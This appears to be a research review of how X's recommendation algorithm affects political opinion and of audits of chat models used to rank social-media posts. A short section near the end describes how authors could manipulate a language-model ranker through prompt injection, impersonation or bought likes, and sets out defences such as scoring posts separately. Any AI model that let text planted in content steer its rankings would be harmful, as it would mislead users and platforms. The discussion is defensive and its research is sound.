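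That is a small change for any one person, but X has a large audience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra cites a Pew estimate that 21 percent of American adults use X, or about 54 million people. The average effect across all of them is probably smaller than 0.12, because occasional users see less of the feed than the participants did.

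The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization; the combined estimate was −0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, but that can't fully explain the result, because a later experiment changed affective polarization by re-ranking posts on X to show less partisan hostility.

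Republicans and independents account for most of the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views barely moved. Yet the algorithm changed Democrats' feeds more. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political posts Democrats saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. The sample is too small to test the difference between the groups reliably, but the results suggest that the extra posts mainly persuaded people already sympathetic to them.

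### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift

People who switched the algorithm off did not move back to the left. Their score on the combined index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison included about 3,760 people, three times as many as the comparison for switching on, so it would very probably have detected a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

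Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by whom people follow. Among 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts they collected, those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not more liberal accounts or news outlets. These new follows also changed the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts. Among people who started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who then spent seven weeks on the algorithm than for those who did not. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. Someone who switched the algorithm off after following these accounts would keep seeing their posts.

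The table fits this account. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along, which suggests that most of its effect comes early and then lasts. But nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the persistence by comparing different people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, though they could not rule out differences in personality.

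New follows may explain only part of why the changes in opinion persisted. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 points, half the 7.4-point change in views of Zelensky. Some people may simply have kept an opinion once they had formed it.

The same mechanism could explain a null result from Meta. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Companion studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Facebook also found no detectable effect on opinions.

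The users in the Meta experiment had been on an algorithmic feed before the study began, so it corresponds to switching the algorithm off on X, which also had no effect on opinion. Nobody has published the opposite test for Facebook or Instagram, switching the algorithm on for people new to it, so we can't tell from the 2020 results whether those feeds influence opinion.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some further support, since leaving also removes posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In another study, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

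### What X showed to automated accounts in 2024

Automated test accounts let researchers control whom an account follows and how it behaves, but they can't show how a feed affects opinion. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 such accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, thirty followed right-leaning media and Republican politicians, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. None liked, clicked or replied. The researchers tested X's 2024 ranker and based their description of it on code Twitter had published in 2023.

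The accounts that followed nobody come closest to showing X's defaults. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones received 30.2 percent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9 percent. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4 and 20.8 percent. The exposure measure gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. In a 500-post timeline, the hundredth post counts about 30 percent as much as the first. Ye and colleagues based this weighting on how views are spread across an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which is a rough guide to how people scroll through X.

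Accounts that followed one side mostly received recommendations from that side. To measure this, the researchers compared each author's exposure in partisan and balanced accounts' feeds:

amplification = ((exposure in partisan feeds + 1) / (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1) × 100%

Exposure is counted per 1,000 posts. An author with an exposure of 5 in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 3 in balanced accounts' feeds has an amplification of 50 percent. Among authors whom X amplified, amplification averaged 37 percent in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 30 percent in right-leaning ones. A tilt that affected every account equally would cancel out of this ratio, so these figures measure personalization and can't show whether the feed leans one way overall.

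*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline, which can show such a lean. It describes 1,120 accounts that browsed X from 5 to 28 November 2024. Each account had one of 14 profiles based on census data and Pew's survey of political types. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the profile and the post's text, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account used both the For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers could compare the two for the same account.

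The table gives the share of each kind of post in the Following feed, then the relative change in For You.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning accounts | Change, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
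| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The changes of −6.1, −1.4 and −4.0 percent are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Right-leaning posts rose from about 15 percent of the feed to about 18 percent, and toxic posts rose from 4 percent to a little over 5. For You showed more right-leaning posts to accounts on both sides, which looks more like a general tilt than personalization.

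However, the baseline could hide some of X's influence, because the accounts began by choosing whom to follow from X's own page of suggestions. Their Following feeds already held more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, and if the suggestions leaned right, the comparison would miss that effect. GPT-4o's choices also affected the data X collected about each account, and GPT-4o may not accurately imitate how a "Populist Right" voter uses social media.

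With AI agents, researchers can change one detail of an account while keeping its behaviour fixed. Morosini and colleagues varied the age, apparent gender and location that X could see. None of the average effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within single profiles, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so X may respond to these details differently for different kinds of user.

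### Whether the ranker favours the right as such

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company's own researchers, working with academics, ran an experiment with about two million users and found that the algorithm already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. A ranker could produce this result by favouring a political side, or by favouring a style of posting more common on that side.

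Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tried to separate these explanations using feeds collected from 806 American users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its code. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Among 376 politically matched users, Musk's own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the algorithmic feeds of 179.

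This is evidence against a simple rule that rewards conservative accounts for being conservative, but it doesn't mean the feed is neutral. If right-leaning accounts gain because they post more agitating material and because the owner promotes them, users still see more of those accounts. The analysis is also correlational, and its results are hard to connect to the code. It found that accounts with paid blue ticks were no more visible than unverified accounts, although the code Twitter published a month later multiplied the scores of accounts with paid ticks.

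Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes a similar view of the 2023 experiment. He told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political content, which in this case happened to be more conservative, and that the same process could favour other politics elsewhere. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of the whole feed, including any influence of its owner's preferences.

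### Replies and hostility

A ranker trained on engagement may show people politics they dislike because they reply to it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what users said they valued with what X showed them. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024, according to *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026). Posts from followed accounts reflected the users' stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values, especially for Democrats.

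Replies were the form of engagement that clashed with people's values. They made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. A user who argued with an infuriating post therefore gave the ranker a much stronger signal to show similar posts than a like would have. The August 2026 weights still favour replies over likes, though less strongly.

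The study is observational, and Epstein told Gault that he did not know why Democrats were affected more. The audit by Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern, with toxic posts rising by 80 percent for left-leaning accounts. Replies can't explain that rise, because those accounts never replied to anything. X may have had more hostile right-wing posts to show them.

Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, had earlier surveyed users about individual posts from their feeds, and Efstratiou and colleagues used the data from that survey. Posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side than posts from the chronological feed did. Users also valued the algorithm's political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. These findings are compatible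 with the seven-week experiment's null result on affective polarization, because a post can briefly annoy someone without changing their survey answers weeks later.

### Misinformation and the scoring formula

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, find a different problem with the weighted sum. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker and simulated how it would spread posts from a collection of 40 million about the 2024 election. They labelled posts by the reliability of the linked websites. These labels covered only 2.2 percent of the collection and do not show whether a particular claim is true.

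In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for unreliable sources and 46.4 percent for reliable ones. The sum therefore gives unreliable sources more exposure than they would get if posts needed thoughtful responses to spread.

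Their remedy is to multiply the score by a gate that stays nearly closed until a post's expected replies and quotes pass a threshold:

new score = old score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/s))

T is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how gradually the gate opens. Suppose post A scores 0.33, with 0.03 from replies, and post B scores 0.27, with 0.20 from replies. With θ at 0.10 and s at 0.05, A falls to about 0.07 and B to about 0.24, so B overtakes A. In the simulation, such gates narrowed the gap in spread between unreliable and reliable sources without reducing total engagement. Changing the weights had little effect on the gap or widened it.

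The title of Li and Gao's paper overstates what happened on X. In a sample of labelled posts, those linking to unreliable sources received on average a third as many views as those linking to reliable ones. Li and Gao show that the formula helps unreliable sources compared with a different formula, but not that these sources reach more people overall.

The remedy also depends on replies being thoughtful, and the work of Epstein and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that they are. If people often reply to posts because they are angry, a gate that lets posts through when they are predicted to draw replies could suppress some false stories while promoting political posts written to provoke. Li and Gao's simulation measures exposure and engagement, so it could not detect that effect. A platform would need to test the gate on real users and measure hostility as well as the reliability of links.

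### No causal test of the Grok-based feed

Searches up to early December 2026 found no causal study of X's feed as it has worked since late 2025. Bekavac and Mayer wrote in November 2026 that no scholarly work had analysed the 2025 Grok integration. Li and Gao repeated their simulation with a transformer and tried the weights X published in August 2026, but they trained their model on posts from 2024 and had no access to X's live model.

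The older findings give some reason to expect a political lean in the current feed, because Phoenix also learns from engagement and X still rewards replies. But they can't establish the lean's size or even its direction, because X has since changed the ranker, the weights and the labels that keep posts out of the feed, and its user base has probably changed too.

To measure what X's feed shows now, researchers could run the 14 profiles from the AI-agent audit again and compare the results with those from 2024. Measuring the feed's effect on opinion would require another randomised experiment, ideally with people who had not already spent years on the algorithmic feed. Even when the 2023 experiment began, only about a quarter of its participants were using the chronological feed.

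## What chat models pick when asked to rank posts

Outsiders cannot run X's live ranker, but anyone can give a chat model a list of posts and ask it to choose among them. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan and colleagues, April 2026) did this with three models and found that the models favoured polarized posts and left-leaning authors. A preference for news probably explains a lot of the preference for polarized posts. The preference for left-leaning authors was smaller in a follow-up with better data on the authors.

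### Picking ten posts from a hundred

The audit tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, the researchers drew 100 posts at random from one platform's pool of 5,000 and asked a model for the top ten. The model received only the text of the posts, without author names, like counts or information about who would read the feed.

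Of the six prompts, the neutral one read only "Rank these posts." The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw likes and comments, inform people, or provoke debate.

Combining three models, three platforms and six prompts gives 54 conditions, each with 100 trials. Across these 5,400 trials, the models were shown 540,000 posts and picked 54,000, producing one list per trial. The paper describes all 540,000 as selections, which overstates the number of choices tenfold. Many of the posts shown were repeats, since the three pools together held only 15,000.

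### Polarized posts, or posts about the news?

The researchers gave each post a polarization score from 0 to 1 and compared the models' picks with the pool. Averaged over models and platforms, the picks scored 0.231 higher when the prompt asked for debate, 0.157 higher when it asked for engagement, and 0.149 higher even when it asked for informative posts. With the neutral prompt, which gave no objective, the picks still scored 0.208 higher, the second-largest increase among the six prompts.

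When Claude and Gemini chose posts from X for a general audience, their picks scored a little lower on polarization than the pool. The claim in the paper's abstract that polarization rose in every configuration is therefore slightly overstated.

To compare polarization with other features, Pagan and colleagues report the share of variance it explains, which averages R² = 0.055. Turning their conversion formula around gives the difference in standard deviations:

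d = 2 × √(R² / (1 − R²)) = 2 × √(0.055 / 0.945) ≈ 0.48

The picks therefore scored about half a standard deviation above the pool (d = 0.48). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 68 percent of the picks would be more polarized than the pool's average post. That is a large change in a feed, even though 5.5 percent of variance sounds small. The formula relating R² to d assumes two groups of equal size, but these models picked one post in ten. Adjusting for this gives an R² of about 0.02 for the same d, so it is safer to rely on d.

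A bigger problem is that the polarization score may partly reflect a post's topic. The researchers took both the score and the topic of each post from a language model that other researchers had trained to classify tweets by topic, and the two measures are closely correlated. The last two columns of the table average the results over all models and prompts.

| Platform | Average polarization score in pool | Posts on news and social issues in pool | Rise in score among picks | Rise in news share among picks |
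|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 44.6% | 0.199 | 18.5 points |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 77.5% | 0.095 | 10.0 points |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82.3% | 0.103 | 11.4 points |

The polarization score probably depends in large part on whether a post is about public affairs at all. The averages in the table are close to what they would be if every news post scored 1 and every other post scored 0. Under the debate prompt on X, the score rose by 0.412 and the share of news posts rose by 41.8 points. A calm post about a flood warning could then count as polarized, and "polarization by default" might be better described as a tendency to pick news by default.

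More news isn't obviously bad. In the 2023 experiment on X, posts from news organisations were less than half as common in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one, so a chat model might instead shift a feed toward more news. But nobody ran an engagement-trained ranker on the audit's posts, so the results only show how the models' picks differ from a random draw. They can't show whether replacing an existing ranker with a chat model would make a feed more or less polarized.

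The prompt had a much stronger influence on toxicity, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1. The average post in the three pools scored about 0.13. When the prompt asked for engagement, Claude's picks scored 0.138 higher, roughly double the average, and Gemini's scored 0.120 higher. When it asked for informative posts, both models' picks scored about 0.10 lower, which removes most of the toxicity. GPT-4o Mini's picks shifted in the same directions but by less, +0.028 and −0.055. The models had no data on what this audience clicks, so they must have learned in training to associate hostility with engagement. A company that replaced its click predictor with a chat model and asked it for "engaging" posts could bring back the problem it was trying to fix.

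### Left-leaning authors

For posts from X, the researchers also estimated the authors' politics, classifying 17.9 percent of authors as left-leaning and 43.4 percent as right-leaning. Averaged over models and prompts, left-leaning authors' share was 9.0 percentage points higher among the picks than in the pool (about 27 percent), and right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points lower (about 39 percent). Right-leaning authors were still the largest group among the picks, although the researchers write that the recommendations "invert" the pool's political composition.

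The gap depended heavily on the prompt. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points under the debate prompt (the paper's main text gives this as 0.167 points) and 14.4 under the neutral prompt. They gained nothing when the prompt asked for posts likely to go viral. Right-leaning authors lost 12.4 points under the informative prompt and gained 3.6 under the engagement prompt.

These figures call for caution because the people who wrote the posts never stated their politics. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, guessed it from profile bios and posts, and the researchers accepted a guess only when both models gave the same answer. That rule prevents some errors, but the two models may share stereotypes. The method is also somewhat circular, because the same words could lead one language model to label a writer left-wing and another to pick the post.

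The sample of 279 authors is small too. The percentages correspond to 50 on the left and 121 on the right. The models made thousands of picks, but the left's advantage depends on what those 50 or so people wrote, and a few prolific or unusually articulate ones could account for much of it.

The researchers also cut every post off at 200 characters to save money. This probably matters most for Reddit, where posts are often long and the point may come late.

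### Is it politics, or topic and style?

A model can pick more left-leaning authors without favouring their opinions. If left-leaning people in the sample wrote more about public affairs, or wrote about them more politely, a model that ranks news higher and insults lower would pick those people more often.

The differences between prompts offer some support for this. The two prompts that gave the left its largest reported gains also raised the share of news on X the most. The informative prompt, which steered models away from toxic posts, was the worst for right-leaning authors, while the engagement prompt, which steered models toward toxic posts, was the only one that helped them. But topic can't fully explain the results, because the prompt about a general audience slightly reduced the share of news on X and right-leaning authors still lost 10.5 points.

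Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested this more directly in a follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2 November 2026). They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had told YouGov their politics, age, income and other characteristics. The design was otherwise similar, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of the older Gemini model.

Models favored posts from both ends of the self-reported political spectrum over posts from the middle. The table compares the posts that models picked with those they passed over when they saw only the text, averaged over prompts.

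| Author's stated ideology | Share of authors | Difference among picks |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20.4% | +3.8 points |
| Centre-left | 20.7% | about +0.9 points |
| Centre | 31.3% | −4.9 points |
| Centre-right | 17.2% | −2.4 points |
| Right | 10.4% | +2.6 points |

Relative to its size, the right gained slightly more than the left, growing by about a quarter compared with about a fifth. But when the neighbouring groups are included, everyone left of centre gained about 4.7 points in total and everyone right of centre about 0.2. That is still a mild lean to the left, around half the size of the original estimate, but the clearest losers are moderates, who lost almost 8 points under the informative and debate prompts. The April audit could hardly have detected this loss, because its method classified only six of the 279 authors as centre-left or centre-right and none as centrist.

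The researchers then fitted a statistical model that uses the author's characteristics and the posts' measured features, such as topic, length and tone, to predict which ten posts get picked. If political differences came only from the posts' features, they should disappear in this model. The right's advantage did disappear. The left's advantage shrank but remained statistically significant for all three chat models, and the centre's disadvantage remained for two. The typical demographic difference that was significant at the start shrank by about a third.

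A preference for certain topics and styles explains a good part of the lean, but not all of it. The rest could be a political preference, or it could equally be a quality the researchers did not measure, such as how well a post argues its case. The topic labels are also broad enough to put a tax proposal and a murder trial in the same category, so some of the rest may still be a preference for certain topics. A stronger test would ask models to choose between posts that match on topic, length and tone but argue for opposite conclusions.

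The gap widened when the models also saw follower counts, like counts and the authors' stated characteristics. The left's gain rose from 4.0 to 8.2 points, and the right's fell from 2.1 to 1.0. Most of the change in the models' picks came from the follower and like counts, and the authors' characteristics added little. Twice as many of the authors were Democrats as Republicans, and the likes on their posts may partly reflect the tastes of a similar audience. A ranker may therefore still produce politically slanted rankings if a platform hides authors' politics from it but shows it like counts.

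### Newer models and personal histories

All three companies have since released much more capable models, and no one appears to have repeated these audits on the current generation. The nearest substitute is *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), which used YouTube viewing records to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 alongside the older GPT-4o Mini. Unlike the earlier audits, it gave the models a user's history.

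Each model received summaries of ten videos a person had watched in a row and of the 30 videos YouTube suggested next, then re-ranked the suggestions. The study covers 9,848 such sessions from 97 Americans. Its main results concern right-leaning sessions because few leaned left.

The researchers measured how often a video of a given kind ranked above a randomly chosen video of another kind. A score of 0.5 means neither kind tends to rank higher. In YouTube's own order, videos that shared the viewer's political side scored 0.50. When prompted only to match the viewing history well, the models raised this to between 0.59 and 0.71. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up.

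| Conspiratorial or extreme videos | GPT-4o Mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Model asked only to match the history | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Model also told to diversify and to demote such videos | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

These models did not consistently favor the left. When given artificial viewing histories that kept the topic constant, they ranked videos from the viewer's own political side higher, whether that side was left or right. When one video matched the topic of the viewer's history and another matched the viewer's side, the models favored the topic match on abortion and immigration but tended to favor the side match on elections. If a ranker knows the user's politics, its own political lean may therefore be less of a concern than how closely it follows the user's.

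A much simpler system, which ranked videos by how closely their embeddings matched the viewer's history, showed the same tendency, scoring 0.69 for the viewer's own side and 0.68 for extreme material. Unlike that system, the chat models could be made to promote different videos by adding a few sentences to the prompt. Their rankings then matched the viewer's topics less closely, but still somewhat more closely than YouTube's order did.

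The comparison with YouTube has limits. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, YouTube had already chosen the 30 candidates, and the models only changed their order. GPT-4o Mini also labelled which videos were extreme, and when the researchers checked its labels against human judgements, the two agreed on only 62 percent of the videos it had flagged.

Outsiders cannot see why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently from the other models. It refused 590 of 600 requests that explicitly asked for partisan ranking, so it may have safeguards that also affect its ordinary choices. A platform that switched models could get a noticeably different feed even if it kept the same prompt.

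### How chat models choose news

Audits of news selection have found mixed political leans. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models with web search for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. They compared the outlets the models linked to with those Google News returned. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to slightly more left-leaning ones.

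GPT-4o Mini therefore leans left when it picks posts and right when it finds news. These results are compatible because their baselines differ. News sources to the right of Google News might still be left of centre, and Minici and colleagues cite earlier work that found a left-leaning bias in Google's own results. The tasks also differ, since a model that searches the web depends on what the search engine finds. Calling the model left-wing is too crude a summary of how it will rank a feed.

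The models also drew on fewer outlets than Google News. For each topic, Google News returned about 20 outlets over the week, Claude 13 and GPT-4o Mini 11. GPT-4o Mini gave higher positions and more links to outlets that have publicly documented partnerships with OpenAI. Licensing deals could cause this unintentionally by making some articles easier to retrieve, but a platform's users would still have reason to want to know about it.

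An outlet's name can also sway a model. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models three articles about each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick the one with the best journalistic standards. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names without changing the articles, right-leaning articles were picked more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

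This bias towards trusted names can't explain the results for posts on X, because those models were given only the text. It would matter in a deployed ranker that is also given names. Trusting a source can be reasonable, since a newspaper's record of accuracy is relevant evidence, but here the source's name changed the verdict on identical text.

Telling the models not to be swayed by their preconceptions about outlets hardly helped and sometimes made the skew larger. More specific instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, telling it to focus on price raised the share of trials in which it picked the cheapest from 48.4 to 70 percent. The prompt that worked in the YouTube study was also specific, naming the kinds of video to demote. An instruction like "be fair" relies on the model's own judgement of what is fair, which may itself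 be skewed.

### The order of the list

A chat model has to receive the candidates in some order, and that order affects what it picks. To measure the effect, *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes shuffling the same candidates several times and comparing the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

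Ten posts make 45 pairs. If two rankings put 36 pairs in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, Kendall's tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6. Identical rankings score 1. If a model judged only the posts and not the order in which it saw them, its rankings before and after researchers shuffled the posts would score close to 1.

Some of the clearest figures on how order affects a model's choice come from a simpler task, choosing between two texts. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, and presented each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B took the first description 73 percent of the time on products, and GPT-4 did the same on films. On research papers, Qwen2.5 favoured the second text, taking the first only 40 percent of the time.

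*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the published records to count how often a model chose by order alone, picking the first text both times or the second text both times when a pair was shown in both orders. This happened for 40 percent of items in the median run, with a range of 8 to 84 percent across runs. These are older models choosing between closely matched texts, where order should matter most. A model would presumably choose more consistently between a brilliant post and a piece of spam.

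Presenting every pair in both orders cancels the advantage of going first, but it can make a strong preference look weak. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Overall, it would choose machine-written text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58 percent of the time.

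The post-picking audits used random lists, so order should not have created the political lean, though it would still affect which individual posts the models picked. On a real platform the order is rarely random, because an earlier ranker that uses less compute usually supplies the candidates with its highest-ranked posts at the top. A language model that tends to pick early items would then repeat part of that ranking, including its tilt toward engagement, while appearing to rank the posts independently.

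*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes two causes of this bias. One is how language models encode the position of words. The other is training data in which relevant passages tend to come early, which trains the model to focus on early passages.

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) lists several remedies for this bias, including combining the results of repeated rankings, choosing items one at a time, correcting the scores afterwards, and training models to ignore order. Repetition is the simplest, but ranking five shuffled lists uses five times as many tokens, and cost is already the main obstacle. Scoring every post separately, as X's ranker does, eliminates the problem.

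### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models favour text that language models wrote. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had the five models write alternatives. Language models then chose between the human and machine versions. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and language models chose the machine-written version.

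| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with people matters because machine-written text might be better. For papers and films, people also liked GPT-4's versions, so much of the models' preference there could reflect quality. The models' preference is harder to explain that way for products, because people preferred the human-written descriptions by a wide margin. But only six people judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the human results preliminary.

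In a published response, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that the models may be reacting to surface style rather than recognising a machine author. Yu also suggested that amateur human writing may seem less polished even when its substance is equal, and asked for a comparison with expert writers. Both points are fair, but they affect the explanation more than the consequences, because a person's post would still rank below a smoother version of the same post even if style were the only reason.

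Żatuchin's reanalysis makes the style explanation more likely. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each should have preferred its own descriptions especially strongly. Pooled over all three kinds of item, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's general habits would predict, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points. The models instead shared similar preferences, and all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

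Because chat models tend to favor the same kinds of text, a post polished by one company's model should also rank well with another's. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid a disadvantage. On social media that price might be small, since free chatbots can rewrite a post in seconds. The greater loss could be variety, if people who write in dialect, in a second language or just in their own way learn that smoother writing ranks higher.

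No one seems to have tested this with real posts in a feed. Product descriptions are meant to sell, and a model asked to find the funniest reply might have quite different preferences. The follow-up audit did find that models choose longer posts and ones with fewer mentions of other users, even when researchers account for topic. An author could easily change a post's length and the number of users it mentions.

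### Text written to influence the ranker

A ranker that reads the text of a post gives the author some influence over the ranking. Most of that influence is legitimate. Writing clearly to rank higher is no worse than writing clearly to please an editor. The influence becomes manipulation when the text raises a post's rank without making the post any better for readers, for example by imitating a trusted source or using prompt injection.

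The product experiment suggests how much wording can affect a model's choice even without any attempt to deceive. Given two descriptions of the same product, models chose GPT-4's 89 percent of the time, while people usually chose the other. An advertiser could therefore make an edit that improves its position with the ranker but makes its text less appealing to customers. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) examines brand bias and manipulation in a similar setting, chat models' recommendations of skincare products, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge.

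Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to rival sources 80 percent of the time when given the organisation's name, but only 53 percent when given its X handle. The model had not reliably connected the account with the organisation. This is unfair to the real account, and it suggests that a model may judge a name by how it looks. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this.

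Like and repost counts can also mislead a ranker. In the November follow-up, Pagan and colleagues found that the posts the models picked averaged 2.8 likes when the models saw only text and 7.8 when they also saw each post's like and repost counts. Bought likes could therefore boost a post twice, first in any engagement-trained ranker that gathers the candidates and again when the language model reorders them.

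Platforms can block some of these routes by limiting what the model sees. They can remove names and like counts from the prompt, or replace a name that users can edit with a verified identity. They can also score each post in a separate request, so that hidden wording in one post cannot affect how the model scores the others. Requiring the model to return only a list of post numbers, as the post-picking audits did, stops a malicious post from triggering other actions, but the post could still get an undeserved place on the list.

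A simple warning in the prompt is probably a weaker defence, since an instruction to ignore news outlets' reputations failed. Reducing differences in style looks more promising. Żatuchin cites research in which rewriting two competing answers in the same style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Rewriting every post would make ranking more expensive by adding another language-model pass. It could also remove a joke's timing or the tone that shows a post is sarcastic, so the ranker would be judging something the author did not write.

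## Re-ranking X to show less partisan hostility

Vague wording is as much of a problem in surveys as in prompts, so social scientists measure an attitude by splitting it into narrow questions. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposed using such questions to rank feeds. Researchers have since tested the idea on X, where a week with less partisan hostility in their feeds made people slightly warmer towards the opposing party. The method works well enough that it matters who writes the questions.

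### From a survey to a score

A societal objective function is a ranking target built from an established social-science measure. Jia and colleagues build one by choosing a measure, writing rules for scoring posts by hand, and then having a language model score posts by the same rules.

Jia and colleagues chose a measure of antidemocratic attitudes that political scientists had used in a study of 32,059 people. It has eight components, each with its own survey questions, such as how comfortable someone would be with close friends from the other party. Those questions are about people, so the researchers rewrote them to rate how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. They also added factors of their own, including "emotion or exaggeration", which appears in the rules for all eight components.

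The table gives scores, assigned by hand, for this invented post: "Republicans in the statehouse just closed our only hospital. Liars and cowards, all of them. People will die, and no Democrat should ever work with them again." The first set of scores follows a literal reading of Jia and colleagues' rules, which use a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong). The second set uses the simpler yes-or-no questions that researchers later used on X.

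| Component | Definition | Score from 1 to 3 | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for opposing partisans | 3 | Yes |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | 2 | No |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | 2 | No |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to elect one's own side | 1 | No |
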